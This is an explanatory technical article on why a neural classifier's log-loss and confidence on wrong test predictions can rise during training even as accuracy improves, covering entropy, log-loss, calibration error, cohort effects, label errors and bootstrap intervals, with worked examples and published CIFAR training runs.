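# Why a classifier's confidence in its wrong test predictions can keep rising during training, and how to diagnose it with entropy and log-loss

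## Confidence, entropy, log-loss and calibration

Late in training, a neural network that classifies images or text often becomes more accurate on test examples while its log-loss, the usual measure of error in its probabilities, gets worse. The network also assigns higher and higher probabilities to the predictions it still gets wrong.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, described how accuracy and probability error diverge in image classifiers. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, traced the worsening probability error to the wrong answers alone. The pattern also occurs in newer networks. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a gradual loss of uncertainty as a general phenomenon of training and fine-tuning, and tests a remedy on image networks and on the language models Llama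 and Qwen. Describing the problem precisely requires a few quantities, all based on the short list of numbers that a network outputs for each input.

### From raw scores to a confidence

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, for example "ship", "truck" or "plane". To build one, people collect examples, label each with its correct class, and divide them into a training set and a test set. The classifier, here a neural network, learns from the training set through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, called weights. Each adjustment aims to lower a penalty, called the loss, on a small batch of training examples. The test set is not used in training, so results on it show how the network handles new inputs.

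An epoch is one full pass over the training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 weight updates per epoch. Mukhoti and colleagues studied an image network trained for 350 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. If a checkpoint is saved after every epoch, the same test set can later be run through each one to see how the predictions change.

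For each input, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the K logits z_1 to z_K into K probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is always the one with the largest logit. The network's confidence is the probability it assigns to that class. The softmax does not ensure that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

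Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes their overall size, called the logit scale. This keeps the classes in the same order but can change the probabilities a great deal. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for ship, truck and plane give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier predicts "ship" both times, but its confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

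### Entropy, which needs no label, and log-loss, which does

Confidence records a single probability. Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution:

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_K ln p_K)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes have equal probability. The maximum is 1.10 nats for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred, so an entropy of 1 nat means a nearly uniform prediction with three classes but a fairly concentrated one with a hundred. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. At a confidence of 0.6, entropy is 0.67 nats if one other class has the remaining 0.4, and 0.95 nats if two other classes split it evenly.

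Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the true class. It is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, and classifiers are normally trained to reduce its average over the training set. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives a log-loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605, with no upper limit as the probability approaches 0.

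The practical difference between the two measures lies in what one must know to compute them. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out, entropy uses only the prediction and needs no ground-truth labels. Anyone can compute it for a photograph that nobody has ever labelled. For the same reason, low entropy shows that the probability has piled up on one class and leaves open whether it is the right class. Log-loss has to pick out the true class's entry in the list, and without a label there is no entry to pick. The two sets of logits above make the point:

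| | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (in "ship") | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Predictive entropy, in nats | 0.832 | 0.441 |
| Log-loss if the photograph shows a ship | 0.408 | 0.143 |
| Log-loss if it shows a truck | 1.408 | 2.143 |
| Log-loss if it shows a plane | 2.408 | 4.143 |

Doubling the logits nearly halves the entropy, regardless of the photograph's true class. It lowers the log-loss if the predicted class is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong.

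The entropy in each column is the sum of its three log-losses, each weighted by the probability of its class. Entropy is therefore the average log-loss that would result if the true classes occurred with exactly the softmax probabilities. When the average log-loss on a test set is well above the average entropy on the same inputs, the probabilities are more concentrated than the test labels justify.

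High confidence in a wrong answer guarantees a high log-loss. If a network assigns 0.9 to the wrong class, the true class gets at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.30. At 0.99, the loss is at least 4.61. Right answers at the same confidences have losses of only 0.105 and 0.010, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Suppose an early checkpoint gets seven of ten test inputs right, with a probability of 0.7 on the true class, and three wrong, with 0.25 on the true class. Its average log-loss is 0.67. A later checkpoint gets eight right, with 0.95 on the true class, and two wrong, with only 0.01 on the true class. Its average log-loss is higher, at 0.96, even though it makes fewer mistakes and has higher confidence in its right answers.

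Log-loss can also stay above zero when every prediction is correct. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that classification error is at its minimum once the true class has more probability than any other class, whereas log-loss reaches its minimum only when the true class has a probability of 1. A network that gives 0.40 to the true class and 0.30 to each of two others classifies the example correctly but has a log-loss of 0.92. The softmax probability of the true class approaches 1 as its logit grows relative to the others, but it can't reach 1 with finite logits, so there is always some loss left for training to reduce. Mukhoti and colleagues observed that confidence on training images kept rising after the network classified all of them correctly.

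A rising test log-loss means that a model's probabilities are getting worse on average. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that, in expectation, log-loss is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities match the true probabilities of the classes given the input. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a network's test accuracy can rise even as its probabilities get worse.

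### Calibration

Whether a confidence of 0.9 is too high cannot be settled from one prediction, since a single answer is either right or wrong and 0.9 is compatible with both. It takes many predictions made at about the same confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that turn out right at that confidence. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated classifier satisfies

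P(predicted class = true class | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) compares calibration to a weather forecast. It should rain on roughly 70% of the days that have a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, seven out of ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7 should be right. A classifier is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

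A well-calibrated model therefore still makes confident errors. One in ten of its predictions at 0.9 confidence should be wrong, so if 2,000 test images receive that confidence, about 200 should be misclassified. High-confidence errors alone are not evidence of miscalibration. Judging calibration requires comparing the number of wrong and right predictions at the same confidence. Among the wrong predictions alone, accuracy is zero by definition, so any confidence would look excessive.

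The usual way to show calibration is a reliability plot, which groups test predictions into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every bar ends on the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the plot does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap may concern very few inputs.

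Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number and takes those counts into account. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, each including its upper edge. If bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, with accuracy acc_m and average confidence conf_m, then

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where the sum runs over all M bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins in their experiments. Three are enough to show the arithmetic, here for 100 test predictions from an invented ten-class network:

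| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.090 |

The ECE is 0.105, and nearly all of it comes from the top bin, where 12 of the 60 predictions are wrong. At an average confidence of 0.95, a calibrated network would have got about three wrong, so the bin has roughly nine more errors than its confidence implies.

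Most papers on this subject report ECE, but its value depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions in five bins and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the formula above gives 0.176 for the same predictions, and half the bins are empty. Nine predictions are very few, but *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also describes ECE as a biased estimator whose error depends strongly on the number of bins. Late in training, most predictions fall into the highest bins, which then dominate the total. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore also report a variant whose bins each hold the same number of predictions.

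*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin. The definition in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) scores each prediction as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracts its confidence, and averages the differences within the bin before taking the absolute value. If the top bin holds 30 predictions at 0.75 that are all right and 30 at 0.95 of which only 21 are right, the first half is underconfident by 0.25 and the second is overconfident by 0.25, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE.

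Even a true ECE of zero doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify its errors. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. ECE measures whether the general level of confidence is right, not whether correct answers get more confidence than wrong ones, so a network can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

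Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct confidence that is too high or too low overall. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves all the predictions towards equal probabilities, a T below 1 sharpens them, and the chosen class never changes. Guo and colleagues fit T once, on held-out data after training, while *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) refits it after every epoch to measure how much of the loss rescaling could remove.

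## Recording entropy and log-loss separately for right and wrong predictions

During training, log-loss on right and wrong predictions can move in opposite directions, but an average over the whole test set doesn't show this. To see the difference, one can split the test inputs at each checkpoint by whether that checkpoint classifies them correctly, and average entropy and log-loss within each group.

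Mukhoti and colleagues plotted log-loss and entropy separately for right and wrong predictions after every epoch of their 350-epoch run. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues split mean confidence the same way in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) to compare image networks trained on single labels with networks trained on the full spread of human votes for each image. The vote-trained networks were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. An average over all images would have shown a smaller difference, since most predictions were right.

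### What to log at each checkpoint

The log needs the accuracy and, for each group, the number of inputs, the mean log-loss, the mean entropy and the mean confidence. In pseudocode:

```
for each checkpoint t:
    load the weights; turn off dropout and random image changes
    for each test input i with label y:
        z         = logits for input i
        logp      = z - logsumexp(z)      # log of the softmax
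        p         = exp(logp)
        pred[t,i] = index of the largest z
        loss[t,i] = -logp[y]
        ent[t,i]  = -sum(p * logp)
        conf[t,i] = max(p)
    right = inputs with pred[t,i] equal to the label
    wrong = all other inputs
    log t and size(right) / size(test set)
    for each group in (right, wrong):
        log size, mean loss, mean ent, mean conf
save pred, loss, ent and conf
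```

Here logsumexp(z) is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Subtracting it from the logits gives the log-probabilities directly. Computing the softmax and then taking its logarithm can fail on the worst errors, because a tiny probability rounds to zero and the loss becomes infinite. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, would add noise to every curve if left on during evaluation.

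The last line of the pseudocode saves the values for each input because most of the checks below need them, and they cannot be recovered from group means. They can also be used later to calculate the AUROC for errors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Storing four numbers for each of 10,000 inputs at 350 checkpoints takes only 56 megabytes.

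Anyone who plans to choose a checkpoint from these curves should compute them on a separate validation set, because a test set used to make that choice no longer gives an unbiased estimate of performance.

### How the groups add up to the totals

Let a be the accuracy and e = 1 − a the error rate. Write L_R and L_W for the mean log-loss of the right and the wrong group. Among n test inputs, the right group has a·n members, whose losses sum to a·n·L_R, and the wrong group's losses sum to e·n·L_W. Adding the sums and dividing by n gives the total test log-loss:

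L = a·L_R + e·L_W

In the ten-input example of the previous section, the mean log-loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.386 = 0.67 at the early checkpoint and 0.8 × 0.051 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.96 at the later one. The right group's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.04, while the wrong group's rises from 0.42 to 0.92. The equation is also a check on the code. If its two sides disagree, the loss the training program reports probably includes something else, such as a penalty on large weights.

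Mean confidence splits in the same way. With C_R and C_W for the mean confidence of each group, the overall mean is a·C_R + e·C_W. Subtracting the accuracy a gives

mean confidence − accuracy = e·C_W − a·(1 − C_R)

The term e·C_W is the wrong answers' contribution to mean confidence, and a·(1 − C_R) is the shortfall from full confidence on right answers, weighted by accuracy. The two are equal when the network's mean confidence equals its accuracy. At 95% accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.97 on right answers, the shortfall is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. Mean confidence on wrong answers must then be 0.0285 / 0.05 = 0.57 for the two to be equal. If it is higher, the network is overconfident overall.

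If confidence on the right answers rises to 0.99 and accuracy stays the same, the balancing value drops to 0.19, not far above 0.10, the lowest confidence possible with ten classes. So the network can become overconfident without any change in its wrong answers, because higher confidence on the right answers lowers the balancing value.

The absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, because overconfidence in some bins can offset underconfidence in others when computing the gap, but not when computing the ECE. When the gap is positive, it also can't exceed the error rate. A network with 95% accuracy and a confidence of 1 in every prediction would have a gap of only 0.05, though its log-loss would be infinite. A small calibration error is therefore little evidence of how confident an accurate network is in its mistakes, so C_W is worth reading directly.

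### Why a confident error outweighs many right answers

A wrong prediction has a log-loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, because the true class can't have more than half of the probability. When the confidence c is one half or more, a wrong prediction has a log-loss of at least −ln(1 − c), whereas a right prediction has a log-loss of −ln c.

With two classes, the loss on a wrong prediction made with confidence c is exactly −ln(1 − c). Suppose the confidence of every prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The loss falls by ln(0.99/0.9) = 0.095 on each right prediction and rises by ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303 on each wrong one. If e is the fraction of predictions that are wrong, the total loss falls only if 2.303·e is less than 0.095·(1 − e), which requires e to be below about 4%.

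| Every confidence moves | Saving per right answer | Cost per wrong answer | Total log-loss falls if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.588 | 1.609 | 26.8% |
| from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.095 | 2.303 | 4.0% |
| from 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.303 | 0.4% |

For a two-class network with 5% errors, total log-loss falls as the network's confidence in every prediction rises to 0.9, then increases from 0.215 to 0.240 as confidence rises to 0.99. At 0.99, the errors account for 96% of the total, although accuracy has not changed.

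### Reading entropy and log-loss together

For the wrong predictions, entropy and log-loss can each rise or fall, and all four combinations are possible. The examples below have three classes, and the network predicts the first class when the true class is the second.

| Entropy | Log-loss | Example | Where the probability went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, 0.90 to 0.38 | Up, 1.20 to 2.53 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) | Onto the wrong answer, at the expense of the true class |
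| Down, 1.09 to 0.74 | Down, 1.20 to 0.71 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) | Away from the third class, mostly to the true class |
| Up, 0.38 to 0.90 | Down, 2.53 to 1.20 | (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Away from the wrong answer, mostly to the true class |
| Up, 0.90 to 1.04 | Up, 1.20 to 1.39 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | Away from both leading classes, to another wrong one |

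Falling entropy on wrong predictions is concerning when log-loss rises, so entropy alone can't identify the problem. Suppose the second of three classes is correct and the predicted probabilities go from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.49, 0.01). Entropy falls by about a third and confidence in the wrong class rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but the probability of the correct class rises from 0.3 to 0.49, so log-loss falls. Someone who watched only entropy would count this as growing certainty in an error.

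*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in real checkpoints. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean log-loss. On data like the training data, entropy and log-loss fell together as accuracy rose. On data from a different distribution, checkpoints with low entropy could keep their accuracy while their perplexity got drastically worse, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Falling entropy is therefore compatible with either falling or rising log-loss, but these results average over right and wrong predictions together, so they don't show which group was responsible.

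A group mean can also combine inputs from different rows of the table. If half of the errors are moving towards the correct class and the other half are becoming more confidently wrong, the mean moves in the direction of whichever half changes more. One can use the saved values for each input to count how many errors fall into each row between two checkpoints.

### When inputs move between the groups

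The group of wrongly classified inputs has different members at epoch 300 than at epoch 100. An input leaves the group when the network starts classifying it correctly, and enters when the network gets it wrong for the first time or again. The group's mean entropy and log-loss can therefore change even if the values for the inputs that stay in the group don't.

Suppose a network makes 100 errors, 60 with an entropy of 0.9 and 40 with an entropy of 0.2. Their mean entropy is 0.62. Later the network corrects 50 of the 60 uncertain ones. The mean entropy of the errors nearly halves, to (10 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.34, even though the network's predictions on the 50 remaining errors haven't changed.

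Log-loss can be just as misleading. Suppose the 60 uncertain errors have a log-loss of 1 and the 40 confident ones a log-loss of 4. Correcting 50 of the uncertain errors then raises the wrong group's mean log-loss from 2.2 to 3.4. The group's entropy falls while its log-loss rises, which is the suspicious combination, even though the network has only improved. If the test set also has 900 right answers with a mean log-loss of 0.05, and the 50 corrected inputs join them with a log-loss of 0.5, the right group's mean rises too, from 0.05 to 0.07. Both groups' means have risen, but the mean over the whole test set has fallen from 0.265 to 0.240.

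Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. In the usual medical example, a better scan finds mild disease in people previously classed as healthy. Moving them from the healthy group to the sick group raises average survival in both groups, although nobody lives any longer.

Networks do reshuffle their errors in this way. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted "forgetting events", in which a training example goes from right to wrong, and found that networks forget some examples often and others never. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, applied the idea to test data. They define the forget fraction F_e as the share of test inputs that the network gets right at epoch e and wrong at the end, and L_e as the share that it gets wrong at epoch e and right at the end. Then

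final accuracy = accuracy at epoch e + L_e − F_e

Accuracy rises whenever L_e is larger than F_e, even when F_e is large. Experiments with several kinds of image network on three datasets showed forgetting throughout, including in runs where accuracy kept improving. The networks classified many test inputs correctly for much of the training but got them wrong at the end. Across three sizes of one network on ImageNet, the larger networks forgot more, though their accuracy was about the same.

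To separate real changes from regrouping, one can cross-tabulate the inputs by whether the network classified them correctly at each of two checkpoints, and log the mean loss of each cell at both. In the following invented example, a network improves from 93% to 95% accuracy on 10,000 test inputs.

| Status, earlier and later | Inputs | Earlier mean log-loss | Later mean log-loss | Contribution to the change in total log-loss |
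|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, then right | 9,200 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.037 |
| right, then wrong | 100 | 0.40 | 2.50 | +0.021 |
| wrong, then right | 300 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.015 |
| wrong, then wrong | 400 | 2.00 | 3.50 | +0.060 |
| all | 10,000 | 0.163 | 0.192 | +0.029 |

Each cell's contribution is its share of the test set times its change in mean log-loss, and the four contributions add up to the change in overall mean log-loss. The 400 lasting errors account for most of the increase here. Their mean log-loss rose from 2.0 to 3.5 on the same inputs, so the rise reflects a real change in the model's predictions.

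A fixed cohort goes further and follows one set of inputs through all the checkpoints. The choice of cohort affects the answer, as the same invented numbers show:

| Inputs averaged | Earlier | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is wrong at the time | 1.49 | 3.30 | 1.81 |
| Wrong at the later checkpoint | 1.68 | 3.30 | 1.62 |
| Wrong at the earlier checkpoint | 1.49 | 2.13 | 0.64 |
| Wrong at both | 2.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |

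Selecting the inputs that are wrong at the last checkpoint favours a rising curve, because it includes inputs that were right earlier and inputs that happened to be at their worst at that checkpoint. Selecting early errors favours a falling curve for the same reason in reverse. Selecting inputs that are wrong at both the early and last checkpoints avoids the most obvious distortion, but leaves out every correction and every new error. A cleaner option is to train a second network with a different random seed and follow the inputs it gets wrong through the original run's checkpoints, so that the selection can't depend on chance fluctuations in the original run.

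A network may also misclassify the same input differently at two checkpoints, for example by labelling a photograph of a cat as a dog and later as a frog. In *United We Stand*, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (2023) looked at test inputs that groups of networks got wrong at the last epoch and measured how often the same prediction had appeared at earlier epochs. Wrong predictions were less persistent than right ones. They had put false labels into much of the training data, which encourages this kind of instability, so networks trained on clean data may change their wrong predictions less often. Only inputs with the same wrong prediction at both checkpoints can show rising confidence in a particular error, and these can be selected using the saved predictions.

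The total test log-loss averages over the same inputs at every checkpoint, so it can't rise just because inputs move between the right and wrong groups. If it rises, the network has, on balance, lowered the probabilities it assigns to the true classes. The total doesn't show which predictions got worse, but checking it is the quickest way to rule out regrouping as a harmless explanation for a rising wrong-group mean.

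### Wrong and ambiguous labels in the test set

Some of a network's "errors" are mistakes in the labels. If somebody labelled a photograph of a frog as a cat and the network is 99% sure it shows a frog, the prediction is recorded as wrong, and the log-loss on that photograph grows as the network gets better at recognising frogs. If there were enough such photographs, rising confidence in wrong predictions would not be a concern.

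The best-studied case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an automatic method called confident learning to flag 275 test labels that a model's predictions contradicted. Five people then looked at each flagged image, and for 54 images fewer than three agreed with the given label. Those images make up 0.54% of the test set, which is a lower bound on the share of wrong labels because nobody checked the unflagged images.

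A second estimate comes from CIFAR-10H, for which Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human judgments, about 51 for each test image. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) counts a label as wrong when the most common human vote is for another class, which is the case for 0.8% of the images, or about 80.

Wrong labels account for only a small share of a network's errors on the CIFAR-10 test set. A network with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors there. If it disagreed with all 54 to 80 wrong labels, they would account for 11% to 16% of those errors. The true share is probably about half that, because a typical classifier in Guo's measurements disagreed with 47% of the wrong labels, or about 38 images. Among classifiers with accuracies between 92% and 94.5%, mislabelled images made up 5.0% to 6.5% of the errors.

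Mislabelled images can still make up a larger share of the group's total log-loss than of its images. If 38 of the 500 images (7.6%) have a log-loss of 8 and the rest average 3, those 38 supply 18% of the total loss and raise the mean from 3.0 to 3.4, so it makes sense to draw the curves with and without them.

Mislabelled images make up a larger share of a network's errors as the network gets more accurate. Several highly accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers all failed on the same 13 images, and Guo found that 7 of those images were mislabelled. ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, has worse labels overall. Two human relabellings found that 11.1% and 15.7% of its 50,000 validation labels were wrong. By the first relabelling, 28% of the images that a standard network (ResNet-50) got wrong were mislabelled, as were 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one set got wrong.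 Many of the lasting confident errors in a study of ImageNet would therefore be due to bad labels.

The list of test images to exclude for bad labels should come from human judgments, and whoever makes the curves should finalize it before looking at them. Excluding confident errors instead would remove the cases under investigation. It would also remove many good labels. Of the 275 images that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, human reviewers upheld the original label for 221. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared a similar list of flagged images with the votes in CIFAR-10H and found that the human voters were unanimous for over 30% of them.

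Entropy doesn't reliably separate mislabelled images from hard but correctly labelled ones either. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked the entropy of training images across epochs and found that the two kinds could have nearly indistinguishable curves. They therefore use a signed entropy, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label and negative when it doesn't, and sum it over all epochs. Mislabelled images end up with strongly negative sums, while the sums for hard images tend to turn positive as the network learns them. The method relies on how a network behaves on its training images. A hard test image that the network never gets right would also have a negative sum, so on a test set the sum could at most help people choose which images to check.

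The right group also includes examples with wrong labels. If a network's predictions differ from about half of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10, they match the other half and are logged as right. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced such label errors more closely. Of 34 networks tested on the mislabelled ImageNet images for which reviewers had settled on a better label, the one that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones.

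Other images have no single correct label. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 40% see a dog, the best prediction is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that on 50.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, eight fine-tuned networks all gave the same answer while the human annotators were divided. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenting vote among about 51 counted as division. If each person misclicked 1% of the time, about 40% of perfectly clear images would meet that criterion. A more informative result is that a single network's uncertainty correlated only weakly to moderately with human disagreement, at 0.24 to 0.55 across the two datasets. Low entropy is therefore poor evidence that an image is clear.

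Where votes are available, one can replace the single label with the vote shares v_k and compute the log-loss as −(v_1 ln p_1 + … + v_K ln p_K). For the blurred photograph, whose official label is "cat" by majority, a network that gives "dog" 0.7 and "cat" 0.3 has a log-loss of 1.20 by the single label and 0.87 by the votes. The lowest possible vote-based loss is 0.67, the entropy of the votes. If the network moves to 0.99 for "dog", the vote-based loss rises to 2.77, because the photograph is ambiguous enough to make "dog" a reasonable answer but not to justify that much confidence.

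Single labels can make excess confidence look smaller than it is. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fitted a temperature to the same CIFAR-10 network twice and got 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full human votes. The network's logits therefore needed considerably more shrinking to match the votes. The difference comes from images where most people agree with the network but a minority doesn't, because full confidence counts as correct under the majority label.

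### Extreme losses and small groups

A few extreme losses can also shift the mean within the wrong group. Suppose 475 of 500 errors have a log-loss of 2 at every checkpoint, while the other 25 go from 5 to 15. The mean rises from 2.15 to 2.65, although the loss is unchanged for 95% of the errors and the median stays at 2. Plotting the median and the 90th percentile next to the mean shows this, as does plotting the share of errors with a confidence above 0.9. Entropy can't exceed ln K, so single inputs affect its mean much less.

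The group of wrong predictions also shrinks as the network improves, so its averages become noisier. If log-losses within the group have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the mean over 500 errors has a standard error of 0.11. A network with 97% accuracy would make only 30 errors on 1,000 test inputs. The standard error would then be 0.46, and a rise of half a nat in the mean between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

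The bootstrap gives a rough interval for almost any of these quantities. For the wrong group's mean, each bootstrap sample contains as many inputs as the test set, drawn from it at random with replacement. The middle 95% of the wrong group's means across several thousand samples form the interval. Drawing from the whole test set, rather than from the errors alone, lets the number of errors vary as it would in a new test set. When comparing two checkpoints, using the same samples for both and recording the difference in each sample cancels much of the noise, because an input that is hard at one checkpoint is usually hard at the other.

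In small samples these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets of 3 to 100 right-or-wrong answers with a known true accuracy. Bootstrap intervals and textbook intervals based on the normal distribution both contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Even with 100 answers, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the simple bootstrap erratic with fewer than 50 cases when the true rate was 0.8 or higher. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap did better.

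Both studies deal with proportions, but there's little reason to expect the simple bootstrap to do better with mean log-loss, because log-loss has a long tail of large values. The BCa version is the safer choice for that mean. For proportions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes. If 12 of 30 errors have a confidence above 0.9, the Wilson interval for that share runs from 25% to 58%. With so few errors, plotting each one as a dot is more informative than any average.

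These intervals account only for the random choice of test inputs. Training again with a different random seed can produce different errors and a different curve, and resampling from one run can't show that variation. If computing time allows, it helps to repeat the training a few times and plot every run.

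## What the curves showed in three published training runs

Three studies from 2017 to 2020 tracked test log-loss and test error through long training runs on small colour photographs. In each run, log-loss reached its minimum well before error did. Only the 2020 study plotted right and wrong predictions separately, but we can also draw some conclusions about the wrong ones from the other two studies' numbers.

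The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, changed during two of the runs. People often start with a high rate and lower it later because smaller updates let the weights settle.

### A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorted into 100 classes. The learning rate dropped to a tenth at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Test error and test log-loss both fell sharply at the first drop. Log-loss then rose over the rest of the run, while error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues conclude that large networks do overfit, fitting the training data at the expense of new data, but that the damage appears in the probabilities rather than in the predicted classes.

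*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that the error in the same plot first rose by one to two points after epoch 250. It fell below its earlier level only after the second drop in the learning rate, and even then log-loss remained above its level at epoch 250. So for part of the run the network got worse by both measures, as in ordinary overfitting. The two measures diverged late in the run, when smaller steps improved the predicted classes without restoring the quality of the probabilities.

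Guo and colleagues rescaled the log-loss to fit on the same axis as the error, so the plot shows its shape but not its size. The curve also averages over the whole test set, so it doesn't separate out the wrong predictions. We can still roughly estimate the confidence in those predictions from results that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, which include an ECE of 12.67% for a network of this design on CIFAR-100. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 12.67 percentage points. By the formula in the previous section, wrong answers then contributed at least 0.127 to mean confidence (the term e·C_W). With an error rate of 27%, mean confidence in wrong answers was at least 0.47, compared with 0.01 for an even spread over the classes.

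In the same study, ECE grew with the network's depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues say they can't claim these links are causal.

### 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate

Since log-loss started rising after a cut in the learning rate, the cut itself might be to blame. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, describe a run without one. They trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, on CIFAR-10. They kept the learning rate constant, put no penalty on large weights, and continued for 4,000 epochs:

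| Epoch | Training log-loss | Validation log-loss | Training error | Validation error | Norm of the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% | 27.5 |

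The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, a measure of their overall size.

Validation log-loss more than doubled while validation error fell by more than a quarter. As in the CIFAR-100 run, the two did not diverge at every step. Between epochs 100 and 200 the error rose along with the loss, and a third of the total increase in loss happened there. The divergence is clearer from epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, when the loss rose by 0.41 while the error changed by only 0.2 points, or about 20 images in 10,000. The network's predicted classes had almost stopped changing, but its probabilities kept getting worse. The loss kept rising even after epoch 2,000, when the network had no training errors left.

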